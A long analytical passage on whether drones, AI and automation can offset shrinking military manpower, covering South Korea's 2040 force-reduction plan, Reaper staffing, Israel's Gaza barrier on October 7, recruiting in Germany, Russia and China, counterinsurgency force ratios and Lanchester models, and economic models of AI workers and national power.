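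The war also hasn't shown what machines can do against a populous state that uses all its people. Putin has so far chosen not to mobilize another 300,000 Russians. Doing so would give commanders more groups to send through gaps in Ukraine's lines, but it would also send more men into the area where drones kill most efficiently. Ukraine has enough drones to kill many of them. It is less certain that it has enough infantry to deal with the additional groups.

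## Can countries with too few recruits fill the gap with machines?

Ukraine turned to machines in the middle of a war, while South Korea, which faces a much larger North Korean army, can foresee its shortage of soldiers years ahead. The South Korean defense ministry has specified how many people it hopes to replace with machines, so its plan is a good guide to how many a rich, technically advanced country thinks it can replace.

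### A shrinking supply of conscripts

Every able-bodied South Korean man must serve at some point between the ages of 18 and 38, and most spend 18 months as ordinary soldiers. The number of 20-year-old men available fell from 332,000 in 2019 to 257,000 in 2022, according to ministry figures in *Should women serve?* (Park, 2026). The ministry expects 228,000 in 2035 and 120,000 in 2043, so almost four fifths of the fall between 2022 and 2043 would come after 2035.

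Even these figures overstate the supply, because some of the men fail the medical examination, do civilian service instead or become officers, as the journalist 송 (2026) points out in *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*. In 2024 Stratfor, an American company that analyzes geopolitics, estimated that South Korea needs about 200,000 new soldiers a year to keep its forces at their present size. After 2040 fewer than 150,000 men will turn 20 each year, so the country would fall short even if all of them served.

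Official forecasts of South Korea's troop numbers have been too optimistic so far. In 2023, the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses projected that the armed forces would shrink to about 450,000 in 2033, but they reached that size two years after the report (Yi 2026, *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military*). If nothing changes, the institute expects fewer than 400,000 troops in 2038.

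### What the 2040 plan replaces, and with what

On 5 August 2026, Ahn Gyu-back, then defense minister, presented a plan to President Lee Jae Myung. NewsTomato's *2040년까지 단계적 병력 감축…국방총인력 50만 목표 2차 국방개혁 착수* (2026) reports that the active force of about 450,000 would shrink by about 100,000 by 2040, and that the share of conscripts in it would fall from 60 to 37 percent. Total defense personnel, which also includes civilian staff and reservists who serve regularly, would fall from about 560,000 to 500,000. The other numbers in this table are calculated from these and rounded.

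| | Now | 2040 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscripts | 270,000 | 130,000 | −140,000 |
| Officers and sergeants | 180,000 | 220,000 | +40,000 |
| Civilian staff and standing reservists | 110,000 | 150,000 | +40,000 |
| All defense personnel | 560,000 | 500,000 | −60,000 |

South Korea would lose 140,000 conscripts and replace 80,000 of them with other people. That leaves 60,000, or 43 percent, for machines and reorganization to cover. The remaining staff would have to do about 12 percent more work on average, a modest increase compared with the 53 percent fall in the number of 20-year-old men between 2022 and 2043. The plan mostly replaces young men who serve briefly with older, better-paid people who stay longer. Some of the 80,000 would each add less than a full-time soldier, though, because standing reservists work only part of the year.

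The ministry also wants about 30 times as many drones by 2040, including aircraft that fly with crewed fighters, uncrewed boats and submarines, and small attack drones. It has not published the current number or the target, so outsiders cannot work out how many crews the fleet will need. Those crews could easily cancel the plan's savings in personnel. If only 2,000 people operated drones today, a fleet 30 times as large with the same number of people per drone would need 58,000 more, almost as many as the plan is supposed to save.

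The ministry plans to have at least 20,000 cheap, expendable drones by 2030. Ukraine's planned purchases for 2025 averaged more than that every two days. The ministry also has a program, with the slogan "500,000 drone warriors", that would teach every soldier to fly a drone, much as they all learn to fire a rifle. It is supplying 11,265 commercial drones for training this year. Wide training would let a unit replace its pilots quickly, but riflemen can't do other work while they are flying drones.

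The clearest case of AI replacing soldiers is on the border with North Korea. About 22,000 soldiers now guard the front-line fence, and Ahn proposed cutting them to about 6,000 by around 2040. AI would monitor the cameras and sensors, and mobile troops would respond to anything unusual, so soldiers would no longer stand along the whole fence. This would free about 16,000 people, more than a quarter of the 60,000.

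### Where the sergeants would come from

The extra sergeants and officers have to come from the same shrinking generation. Lee has proposed letting young men choose between 10 months as an ordinary soldier and 36 months as a sergeant with better pay and benefits. The ministry wants to recruit 50,000 skilled sergeants this way but is reluctant to shorten ordinary service.

The arithmetic supports the ministry. Keeping 130,000 conscripts in uniform takes about 87,000 new ones a year if they serve for 18 months, but 156,000 if they serve for 10. Only 120,000 men will turn 20 in 2043, so 10-month terms can't supply the planned force even if no one is exempt, unless far more men than planned choose to be sergeants.

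Yi reports that experts doubt they will. Applications for short-term sergeant posts are already low, because many young people would rather start a civilian career than give up their freedom for a junior sergeant's pay. The ministry plans to raise a new sergeant's pay to about 40 million won a year by 2029. In an August poll of 1,006 adults, nearly half backed Lee's proposal, but people in their 20s and 30s strongly opposed it, according to The Korea Times' *6 in 10 Koreans back mandatory military service for women* (2026).

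The same poll found 60 percent support for conscripting women. Doing so would roughly double the number of 20-year-olds available in 2043, to about 235,000, slightly more than the number of men expected in 2035. It would do more to fill the gap than any machine in the plan. Opposition lawmakers raised the idea in October, but the head of the conscription agency said the government was not officially considering it. Documented sexual abuse in the armed forces is one reason the debate has gone slowly.

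South Korea hasn't settled any of this yet. Ahn said in August that a reform committee would have to review the plan before asking Lee to approve it. A week later the presidential office promised details of the new enlistment system by the end of 2026 and a start in 2027, according to 이 (2026), *대통령 띄운 ‘선택 모병제’… 靑 “연내 발표, 2027년 시행”*. On 1 October, Lee repeated the aim of a force built around career soldiers, NewsTomato reported. Kang Shin-chul has since replaced Ahn as minister, and Hwang (2026), *Six new four-star generals*, reports that the government made new appointments to six of the eight top military posts on 1 December. The government does not appear to have announced final approval by that date, so the 2040 numbers remain the ministry's proposal.

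### The people behind one Reaper

The savings also depend on support staff, and a single aircraft can need many of them. The MQ-9 Reaper, the large American drone, has a crew of two people, a pilot who also commands the mission and a sensor operator who handles the cameras and helps guide the weapons. Other people launch and land the aircraft, repair it, load its missiles, maintain its satellite link and study the images and other data it collects.

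The US Air Force counts these people by patrol, because keeping one aircraft over a target around the clock takes up to four aircraft and several shifts of crews. Its planning figures from about 2011 put the total at 170 to 190 people for each patrol by the Reaper or its smaller predecessor, the Predator. A rough breakdown shows where AI could help.

| Work | People, roughly | What software could take over |
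|---|---|---|
| Launching, landing, repairing and arming the aircraft near the battlefield | 60 | takeoff and landing, some fault-finding |
| Flying the mission and supervising it from the United States | 45 | routine flying, following a target with the camera |
| Watching the video and writing reports | 80 | most of the watching, first drafts of reports |

The Air Force said at the time that one mission by a crewed F-16 fighter took fewer than 100 people. The comparison favors the F-16 because it flies for a few hours rather than a whole day, but it shows that taking the pilot out of an aircraft doesn't by itself save staff.

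AI is most useful for the largest group, the analysts. Object recognition can find vehicles in hours of empty footage, and the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with the video. If software did three quarters of the analysts' work, half of the flying staff's and a third of the ground crew's, a patrol would need about 82 people instead of 185, and the same number of people could run a little over twice as many patrols.

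The need for ground crew limits how far AI can replace people. If software did all the flying and analysis, the 60 people near the battlefield would still be needed, and the number of patrols per person would only triple. AI can predict which part will soon fail, but a mechanic still has to replace it. Last June the US Marine Corps set up its first squadron dedicated to maintaining large drones, according to 송 (2026), in *드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까…'소총 대신 조종기' 軍이 바뀐다*.

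Armies can get by with even fewer people if they buy machines that nobody has to repair. A small attack drone that flies once needs no landing crew and hardly any maintenance, which is why Ukrainian crews of six are so small compared with the Reaper's 185 people. Some of the work moves to the factories that build the replacements, whose workers don't count as soldiers but come from the same shrinking workforce.

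Faster video analysis may also not reduce the number of analysts, because a commander whose staff can study ten times as much footage may well ask them to do so. Unusual situations, such as a lost communications link or a doubtful target, will still need people with judgment and training. South Korean industry was already short of 6,561 software workers at the end of 2024, so the armed forces will be competing with private companies for the people the new machines require.

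### Israel's fence on October 7

The best-known attempt to guard a border with fewer soldiers failed on 7 October 2023. Israel had finished a new barrier around Gaza in December 2021 at a cost of about 3.5 billion shekels ($1.1 billion). The barrier was about 65 kilometers long and included a six-meter-high steel fence, radars, cameras, remote-controlled machine guns on towers, and an underground concrete wall with sensors to detect tunneling. Soldiers monitored it on screens from a few nearby bases.

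The barrier was supposed to give early warning, so that a small force could hold the border and the army could use its other battalions elsewhere, especially in the West Bank. The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that it had 767 soldiers along the Gaza border on the morning of the attack, or about 12 per kilometer. More than 5,000 people crossed from Gaza that day.

Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, disabled the system in stages. It first fired thousands of rockets, which drove soldiers into shelters and hid the noise of the rest of the attack. Small commercial drones dropped explosives on communications towers and remote-controlled guns, and snipers shot out cameras. Fighters then blew holes in the fence, and bulldozers widened them. Some attackers went directly to attack the bases that ran the system, including the observers' base at Nahal Oz and the headquarters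 of the division responsible for Gaza. With the screens dark and the headquarters under attack, senior commanders took hours to understand how large the assault was. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

If one sentry in a line of human guards falls asleep, the next is probably still awake. But if cameras, guns and radios share a few towers, destroying the towers disables all of them at once. The barrier also reduced the number of soldiers needed by relying on troops who could arrive quickly, and too few of them were within reach.

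The barrier did part of its job, since the attackers did not tunnel under it, and it was not the only thing that failed. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas attack plan more than a year earlier and dismissed it as unrealistic, and observers who had reported suspicious training near the fence complained that nobody had listened. The army left the border thinly guarded partly because it trusted the fence and partly because it believed Hamas did not want a war, a belief that better sensors would not have corrected.

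More autonomy might have solved one of the technical problems. An autonomous gun could have kept firing after the towers fell, unless a drone hit the gun itself. But it might also have shot farmers and protesters, who sometimes approached the fence. Such guns are a more realistic option on the border between the two Koreas, where few civilians go near the fence.

The barrier had saved Israel a few battalions at most, far fewer people than it needed after the attack. It called up about 300,000 reservists within days. In 2024 the army said it was short of about 10,000 soldiers and asked for longer compulsory service, and the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to start drafting ultra-Orthodox men, who had long avoided service. Most of this demand came from the wars in Gaza and Lebanon, not from guarding the fence, but the barrier's failure helped to start the fighting.

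South Korea's plan also depends on sensors that keep working and troops who arrive in time. Along a front of about 250 kilometers, 6,000 guards would be about 24 per kilometer, compared with 88 now. The planned density is twice Israel's on October 7, and South Korea keeps most of its army close behind the border. But North Korea has much more artillery than Hamas had and has often jammed navigation signals in the South.

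Border surveillance can also fail when the sensors work. On 1 January 2022 a man climbed the South Korean fence and walked into the North. Cameras filmed him and an alarm went off, but the soldiers who came to check found nothing wrong and left. AI might have recognized him on the video and prevented that particular failure. Ahn said the ministry would test each stage of the cuts before moving to the next, which is the right precaution if the tests include attempts to destroy the system.

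### Germany, Russia and China

Other large armies also want more soldiers or better ones, but few have South Korea's problem.

| | Target | Shortfall | Main plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 500,000 defense personnel by 2040 | number of 20-year-old men to fall 53 percent from 2022 to 2043 | career soldiers, civilians, drones |
| Germany | about 260,000 active soldiers by 2035 | about 76,000 at the end of 2025 | better-paid voluntary service, with a draft in reserve |
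| Russia | 1.5 million active soldiers | no reliable figure for soldiers; 2.4 million civilian workers by 2030 | signing bonuses, a larger drone force, AI in the economy |
| China | about 2 million, with no announced increase | no known shortage of numbers, but too few skilled recruits | graduates, AI-enabled forces |

Germany has too few people willing to serve. Roughly 300,000 German men turn 18 each year, so the country could fill its gap in a few years if a modest share of them stayed in the army. Since January 2026, men reaching 18 have had to answer a questionnaire about their health and willingness to serve, and volunteers earn about €2,600 a month before tax. If too few volunteer, parliament can vote to bring back a draft. Germany is also buying attack drones, but it is adding them to a larger army. ntv's *So planen Südkorea, China und auch Deutschland die Armee ohne Menschen* (2026)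 links the interest in military robots in all three countries to a lack of recruits, though in Germany, at least, the official targets don't yet replace soldiers with machines.

Russia's army and factories compete for the same men. The country's labor force has shrunk from 76.2 million in 2011 to about 72.5 million, according to *From Russia, With Tokens* in Georgetown Security Studies Review. The labor minister reportedly told President Putin that the country would need at least 2.4 million more workers by 2030. A 2025 study by a Russian state academy claimed that AI could do the work of 3.6 million people by then, mainly by raising productivity 15 to 20 percent. If that happened, the army would recruit more easily and cheaply, because fewer employers would be bidding for the same men.

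The article doubts that Russia can achieve such a rise, which would take annual productivity growth of 2.8 to 3.7 percent. Russia has managed about 1 percent a year over the past decade. An American study using data from late 2024 found that AI had raised productivity by 1.1 percent, and American workers used AI far more than Russian workers did. Russia also lacks advanced chips, capital and researchers. Sber, one of its leading AI companies, reportedly obtained 9,000 graphics processors in the first three years of the war, while Microsoft bought about 500,000 in 2024 alone.

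These are good reasons to doubt the 15 to 20 percent gain, but Russia doesn't need that much. The missing 2.4 million workers are about 3.3 percent of its labor force. Even a gain of 1.1 percent across the whole economy would equal the work of about 800,000 people, a third of the gap. AI has also improved a lot since 2024, so the American estimate is probably too low for 2030. But the obstacles to using AI in Russia seem more serious than the limits of the technology, and they make AI unlikely to fill much of the gap by 2030.

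Weapons are easier to automate than the civilian economy in one respect, because the chips that guide a drone to its target are less advanced and Russia can buy them on the gray market. But its drone forces also need people. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said early in 2026 that Russia planned to expand them to about 165,000 people that year and 210,000 by 2030. If he is right, Russia's drone forces will have more people by 2030 than the entire German armed forces had at the end of 2025.

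China's armed forces have pursued automation without a comparable shortage of recruits. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) describes how Chinese military strategy has since 2015 anticipated a shift toward "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is central. China has published no equivalent of the military AI concept that Russia's defense ministry adopted in 2022, so its staffing plans are hard to judge from outside. ntv reports that China is studying humanoid robots for fighting inside buildings, one of the most dangerous jobs for infantry.

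China's main recruiting problem is getting people who can run complicated equipment, and it has raised age limits for graduates to attract them. Its population is falling fast, but from a very high level. About 9.5 million children were born in China in 2024, so roughly 5 million men will turn 18 in 2042. If the armed forces keep taking about 400,000 recruits a year, they will need about 8 percent of those men. Under its own plan, with 18 months of service, South Korea would need about 72 percent of its 20-year-old men in 2043 to keep its conscript posts full.

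## Can machines occupy a country?

South Korea's plan uses machines to watch a border. If its army had to govern North Korea after a war, it would need to control about 26 million people, most of them civilians. An army wins a battle by destroying the enemy's forces or making them retreat, but an occupier has to get people throughout the country to obey orders and stop hiding fighters, often for years. How much work that takes depends largely on the size of the defeated country's population.

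### Twenty per thousand

In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, Quinlivan (1995) argued that the number of troops needed to keep order depends on the number of inhabitants and has little to do with the number of insurgents. Soldiers have to protect people from insurgents and cut them off from supplies, which requires guards wherever people live. He compared the number of soldiers and police with the size of the population in past operations.

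| Operation | Soldiers and police | Population | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission in Cambodia, early 1990s | about 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
| India against Sikh militants in Punjab, early 1990s | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| United States in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
| Britain in Malaya, 1952 | over 111,000 | 5.5 million | 20 |
| Britain in Northern Ireland | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 20 |

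Planners came to treat the British figure of 20 per 1,000 people as a rule, compared with about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 in the United States in peacetime. In a country of 25 million, the rule requires 500,000 people, as many as South Korea plans to have in its entire defense establishment in 2040. If soldiers serve six months and then spend a year at home, only a third are deployed at any time, so the occupier needs 1.5 million, the size of the active force Russia is aiming for.

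Some of these people can be locals. Police and special constables made up nearly two thirds of the full-time force in Malaya, and Britain recruited most of them locally. With the same mix, the occupier of a country of 25 million would need about 180,000 of its own soldiers there at any time, and more than 300,000 inhabitants willing to serve.

The evidence for the rule of 20 per 1,000 is weak. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", and McGrath, in *Troop Density*, a US Army historical study, finds some of the assumptions behind the figure questionable. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested it in 2011 on 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War. Campaigns with more troops per inhabitant tended to go better, but he found little support for 20 per 1,000 or any other fixed threshold. An American regression on past operations also suggests that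 the chance of success rises gradually, from 50 percent at 16 per 1,000 to 75 percent at 40. In the country of 25 million, the occupier would need 400,000 personnel for a 50 percent chance and a million for 75 percent.

The Dupuy Institute instead measured the number of government troops per insurgent. In its 83 cases, governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won. The ratio may partly measure how popular the insurgents were, since a movement that few people support stays small and is easy to outnumber. This could explain the apparent conflict with Quinlivan. Woodford (2016), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, notes that recent studies generally agree that more manpower goes with better results, although how much is needed is still debated.

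### Fighting people you cannot find

Seymour Deitchman, an American defense analyst, adapted Lanchester's equations to this kind of war in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, published in 1962. Guerrillas can see the regular soldiers and aim at them, while the soldiers have to fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are. If R is the number of regulars and G the number of guerrillas, then

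dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rRG

The first equation comes from the square law and the second from the linear law for unaimed fire. Here r is the rate at which one regular kills guerrillas when only one is in the area. It is small if the area is large or the guerrillas hide well. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

dG/dR = rR / g

so g dG = rR dR. Integrating both sides and rearranging gives

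rR² − 2gG = constant

The regulars win if rR² is larger than 2gG at the start. Suppose there are 1,000 guerrillas, and g is 10,000 times r because a soldier searching blindly for one guerrilla hardly ever hits him. The regulars need more than √(2 × 10,000 × 1,000) ≈ 4,470 soldiers to win. If both sides could see each other and were equally lethal, 1,000 soldiers would be enough for a draw.

This law squares the number of regular troops, so doubling them has the same effect as quadrupling r. Intelligence about who and where the guerrillas are can still be more valuable than extra troops, because it can raise r by a large factor. A state can rarely multiply its army by ten, but an informant who gives the address of a safe house can shrink the search from a district to a single building. In the example, making r ten times larger cuts the number of soldiers needed from 4,470 to about 1,410.

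Blind searching also kills fewer guerrillas as fewer remain. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) notes that in Deitchman's model the guerrillas can lose, but their numbers only approach zero. If the number of regulars stays constant and they kill 4,000 of 8,000 guerrillas in the first year, they will kill only 2,000 in the second and 1,000 in the third. With aimed fire that kept killing 4,000 a year, they would finish in two years. *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (2011) applies the same idea to a whole population divided between two sides, and in that model even a large attacker struggles against a small group spread among the people.

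These equations leave out the civilians the regulars hit by mistake. Suppose 20 of every 100 attacks hit insurgents and 80 hit civilians, and that one person joins the insurgency for every two civilians hit. Every 100 attacks then remove 20 insurgents and create 40. With twice as many soldiers making twice as many attacks, the insurgency grows twice as fast. If better intelligence raises the share of attacks that hit insurgents to 40 percent, every 100 attacks remove 40 insurgents and create 30, and the insurgency shrinks. In this example, more troops help the occupier only if its intelligence is good enough that attacks remove more insurgents than they create.

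Moshe Kress and Roberto Szechtman of the US Naval Postgraduate School developed a fuller model of this kind. INFORMS's *Mathematical Model Shows Why Defeating Insurgent Groups Like Taliban is So Difficult* (2009) summarizes their conclusion that even good intelligence may only contain an insurgency, not end it. When few insurgents are left, they are harder to tell from everyone else, so more attacks hit civilians and new recruits replace the dead.

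Such models are weakest in their assumptions about how civilians react. Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki (2025), in *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare*, try several. Recruitment might stay low until harm to civilians passes a threshold, then rise and level off, or it might fall when the destruction is so great that insurgents lose their shelter and supplies. Under some of these assumptions, using more firepower can lose the war, but they also point to Guatemala and El Salvador, where very brutal campaigns did isolate insurgents from the population. They caution that the link between civilian deaths and radicalism needs better evidence.

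### What AI could add

AI might gather intelligence that an occupying army would otherwise need soldiers to collect. Drones and cameras can watch streets all day, and software can recognize faces, follow vehicles and search phone records for people who meet often. Fewer soldiers would then have to stand at checkpoints or patrol at random.

Even accurate software makes many mistakes when it looks for a few people among millions. Suppose 25,000 of the 25 million inhabitants are insurgents, and a system identifies 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 22,500 insurgents and about 250,000 innocent people, so only one flag in 12 will be correct. An occupier that attacked everyone flagged would fall far short of the one in three correct attacks needed to break even in the recruitment example. To reach that rate, the system could wrongly flag at most about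 0.2 percent of innocent people.

Identifying insurgents accurately is hard but not impossible, because software can combine several kinds of evidence, and soldiers can question a suspect instead of firing at him. But questioning takes soldiers and interpreters, and insurgents will adapt, for example by giving up their phones. Finding them may also depend on neighbors who are willing to talk.

The occupier also begins with worse data than the defender had. Layton, in *Our New Model Robot Armies*, argues that a country can place sensors on its own territory and collect data about it for years, while an invader has to install its network under fire and train its software quickly. This argument applies more strongly to invasion than to occupation, since an occupier has time to build a network and may capture the old government's records. Layton also expects robot forces to need many skilled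 technicians, who would themselves need protection in an occupied country.

### Holding land without consent

How much machines could do depends on what the occupier wants. Past occupiers usually needed inhabitants to work, pay taxes and staff the local administration, which gave the population some power over them. An occupier that wants only minerals or oil, and can extract them with machines, needs much less from the inhabitants. It could fence off the sites and ignore the rest of the country.

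The number of guards would then depend on the length of the fences. Ten mines, each with a 20-kilometer perimeter, would need about 2,400 soldiers at the density Israel had along the Gaza border in October 2023, less than 1 percent of the 500,000 that the population rule requires. Autonomous weapons might cut that number further, and they would fire on a crowd when soldiers might refuse.

The opposing view is that a government draws strength from a territory only if most people there accept or at least tolerate its rule. A robot can stop a car at a checkpoint, but it can't make a shopkeeper want to report a bomb-maker. On this view, hostile inhabitants can stop an occupier from using even its fenced sites, because these depend on roads, power lines, pipelines and ports outside the fence. After 2003, Iraqi insurgents sabotaged the oil pipeline to Turkey so often that it was out of use for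 long periods. Insurgents today could also fly cheap drones over the fence.

*Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* partly supports this view. It finds that in campaigns abroad, coercive strategies need more troops per inhabitant than strategies that try to win people over. An occupier that gives up on consent therefore has a larger troop shortage for its machines to make up.

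But insurgencies have also ended for reasons other than consent. *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021), an Army Times extract from a book by the political scientist Jacqueline Hazelton, argues that governments have succeeded by using force to make people comply, not through democratic reform. In her account, these governments used force against civilians to cut off the insurgents, but they also gained cooperation by making deals with powerful local groups.

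The two sides disagree more about how harshly an occupier would treat the population than about what robots can do. An occupier prepared to kill or expel everyone near the mines would face little resistance there, and machines could make the killing or expulsion easier. An occupier unwilling to do this would still have to live alongside the local people, and ethics, foreign reactions and the risk of retaliation would restrain it more than any shortage of soldiers.

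A state can also win many wars without occupying anything. If it wants to destroy a rival's air defenses, missile factories or navy, it can do that from a distance and leave the rival's government in place. A large population makes a country hard to rule from outside but does not protect those targets. Population is therefore likely to keep more of its value for a state trying to stay independent than for one trying to project power abroad.

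### What occupations have shown so far

No state has tried to run an occupied country mainly with robots, so the evidence comes from occupations that large numbers of people carried out with help from machines.

The American-led coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003 took Baghdad in about three weeks, but it then had only about 170,000 troops in a country of about 25 million, or 7 per 1,000 inhabitants, and an insurgency soon spread. At the peak of the American reinforcement in 2007, coalition and Iraqi forces together reached 20 per 1,000, and violence fell sharply. But at nearly the same time, many Sunni tribes changed sides and began fighting al-Qaeda alongside the Americans, so the drop in violence is not clear evidence for the 20-per-1,000 rule.

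In Afghanistan, troop density stayed much lower. The United States had Reaper drones, constant video and far better weapons than the Taliban, but the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. Drones found and killed many insurgents, but they could not give the Afghan government enough support to survive without foreign troops. People operated these drones remotely, with large staffs, so the failure is weak evidence of what much cheaper and more numerous machines could do.

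Israel has used face recognition at checkpoints in the West Bank, where about 3 million Palestinians live. The software has helped soldiers check people, but it has not enabled the army to withdraw. In October 2023, Israel still had far more battalions there than around Gaza.

Xinjiang, in western China, is the closest thing to a test of mass surveillance without consent, though China has governed it since 1949 and did not have to conquer it first. The region has about 26 million people, nearly half of them Uyghurs, who are mostly Muslim. From 2016 the government used cameras, phone inspections and software that flagged suspicious behavior, and it detained perhaps a million people. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted close to 100,000 advertised security jobs in the region in a single year, or about 4 for every 1,000 inhabitants, on top of the existing police.

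The government gained tight control, but it hired huge numbers of people to do it. It may have needed some of them only while it was building the system. If the region later stays under the same control with far fewer police, that will be better evidence for occupation by machine than anything available now.

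## If soldiers count for less, what counts instead?

Governing a hostile population still takes many people, but destroying a fleet or an air base may take fewer each year. With enough automation, the size of a state's population matters to its military power mainly because it affects tax revenue. AI could weaken that link too if machines also begin to do civilian work.

### How much of the advantage survives

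Hypothetical State A has 10 million people and output of $80,000 a head. State B has 140 million people and output of $15,000 a head, about the same as Russia on both measures. B has 14 times as many people as A but only 2.6 times the GDP, $2.1 trillion to $800 billion. If both spend 5 percent of GDP on their armed forces, B spends $105 billion a year and A spends $40 billion.

How much better A's weapons must be depends on whether people or money limit the size of each side's force, and on which law of combat applies.

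| How strength grows with numbers | Lethality A needs if people set the limit | Lethality A needs if money sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Square law | 196 times B's | 6.9 times B's |
| Linear law | 14 times | 2.6 times |
| Hartley's estimate (exponent 0.7) | 6.3 times | 2 times |

Under the square law, A has no chance if forces are limited by people, since RAND doubts that any air force can do much better than nine to one against a capable opponent. If they are limited by money, A needs 6.9 to one, which is hard but within that range. A could also close the gap by spending 13 percent of its GDP instead of 5, or by allying with two states like itself, since the three would have a combined $120 billion. By Beckley's net measure, A is already twice as strong as B.

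B's money probably buys more than A's, though, because soldiers and factory workers earn less there. If a dollar buys twice as much in B, its budget is worth $210 billion at A's prices, and A needs weapons 28 times as lethal. Automation shrinks this discount because pay becomes a smaller part of the cost of a weapon, and chips, batteries and motors cost about the same everywhere.

### When machines also do the civilian work

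B's remaining lead comes from having 140 million people to run its economy. Economists describe the link between work and output with a production function. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, uses this one:

output = Kᵅ × (X × L)¹⁻ᵅ

L = H + ηM

K is capital, such as buildings and equipment, X is the level of technology, and L is the total amount of work. The exponent α is capital's share of output, often about a third. H is the number of human workers, M is the number of AI workers, and η is how much one AI worker does compared with a person. Sytsma assumes AI can do any job a person can.

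Without AI workers, L equals H, and a state with 10 percent more people produces 10 percent more once its capital has grown to match. If AI workers do nine times as much work as people do, 10 percent more people adds only 1 percent to L and to output. In general, the effect of extra people shrinks in proportion to the human share of all work, H ÷ (H + ηM).

This changes the contest between A and B. Suppose that capital grows in step with work, and that an AI worker in either state produces $80,000 a year, as much as the average person in A.

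| AI workers in A | AI workers in B | A's GDP | B's GDP | B's GDP as a multiple of A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | $0.8 trillion | $2.1 trillion | 2.6 |
| 10 million | 10 million | $1.6 trillion | $2.9 trillion | 1.8 |
| 100 million | 100 million | $8.8 trillion | $10.1 trillion | 1.1 |
| 100 million | 262 million | $8.8 trillion | $23.1 trillion | 2.6 |
| 100 million | 20 million | $8.8 trillion | $3.7 trillion | 0.4 |

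With equal numbers of AI workers, B's lead nearly disappears. But B has a larger economy, so if both states invest the same share of GDP in AI workers, B gets 2.6 times as many and keeps its whole lead. B's population would still matter through the wealth its people had already built up. A overtakes B only if A builds AI workers much faster than its size would suggest.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result from more general assumptions. He assumes that computers can do all valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. In his model, bottleneck work, such as energy, logistics and national security, must expand for the economy to keep growing, while supplementary work, such as the arts and hospitality, need not. Expanding only some of the bottlenecks would soon stop raising output, and the number of people is fixed, so computers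 eventually do part of the work in every bottleneck. From then on, output grows as fast as computing power, even if the population shrinks, and workers' share of income falls toward zero.

That point may be a long way off. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. The computers would then equal 1,000 to 100,000 brains, in a world of 8 billion people. The comparison is crude, because AI already does some skilled work with far less computing than a brain is estimated to use. But it suggests that computing would have to grow enormously before people made up only a small part of the combined capacity.

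The result also depends on machines being able to do all the essential work. Suppose that a fifth of it needs people, and that the economy can't expand the rest without expanding that fifth too. Even if everyone worked only on that fifth, output could rise to only five times its present level, however many AI workers there were. A and B would both reach that ceiling, and B's output would again be 2.6 times A's. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI both as displacing workers and as making each of them more productive. Sytsma finds in an appendix that a lasting lead is still possible when AI replaces people imperfectly.

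Such a ceiling is most likely in physical work. In a 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, Andreas Urbanski cites a Stanford University count in which AI-driven robots still fail nine out of ten everyday tasks. As long as people do most building, repair and care, a populous state keeps much of its economic advantage.

### Factories and parts

Military spending produces weapons only if industry can make them. The United States spends more on its armed forces than any other country, but it can't yet get small attack drones in large numbers. According to Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine's wartime output* (2026), a $1.1 billion Pentagon program will have ordered just under 200,000 of them by February 2027. Ukraine makes about 500,000 a month, so the program's orders equal about 12 days of Ukrainian output.

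Deliveries are also behind schedule. Eleven companies won orders for 22,320 drones after a contest that ended in March 2026, and the Pentagon wanted all of them within four and a half months. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, reports that by 25 August the companies had delivered 13,440 and only three had filled their orders. He thinks the likely cause is a shortage of parts. US law forbids the military to use the cheap Chinese components that Ukraine and Russia rely on, and factories elsewhere don't make enough motors, batteries, sensors and chips. Oral (2026), in *Pentagon'un 1,1 milyar dolarlık dron hesabı tutmadı*, reports that new rules in July 2026 tightened the restrictions, partly by banning Chinese motors and batteries.

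The drones are improving. In the first contest, only 24 percent of them flew 10 kilometers. In the second, all 11 models tested at long range flew 15 kilometers, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 more. It has moved faster on defense. Of the more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems it delivered to its forces in the Middle East in 2026, more than 24,000 were counter-drone systems and about 1,300 were one-way attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026).

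The American shortage is partly a result of the ban on Chinese parts, which Congress could lift in a war against a smaller enemy. In a war against China, the parts would stop arriving even if American law allowed them.

China's purchases of industrial robots reflect its own capacity. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counts them each year. These 2025 totals come from Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) and the agency's Chinese-language report on the same data, with rough rates per inhabitant added.

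| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Per million inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 250 |
| United States | nearly 38,500 | 110 |
| Japan | 36,200 | 290 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | under 300 |

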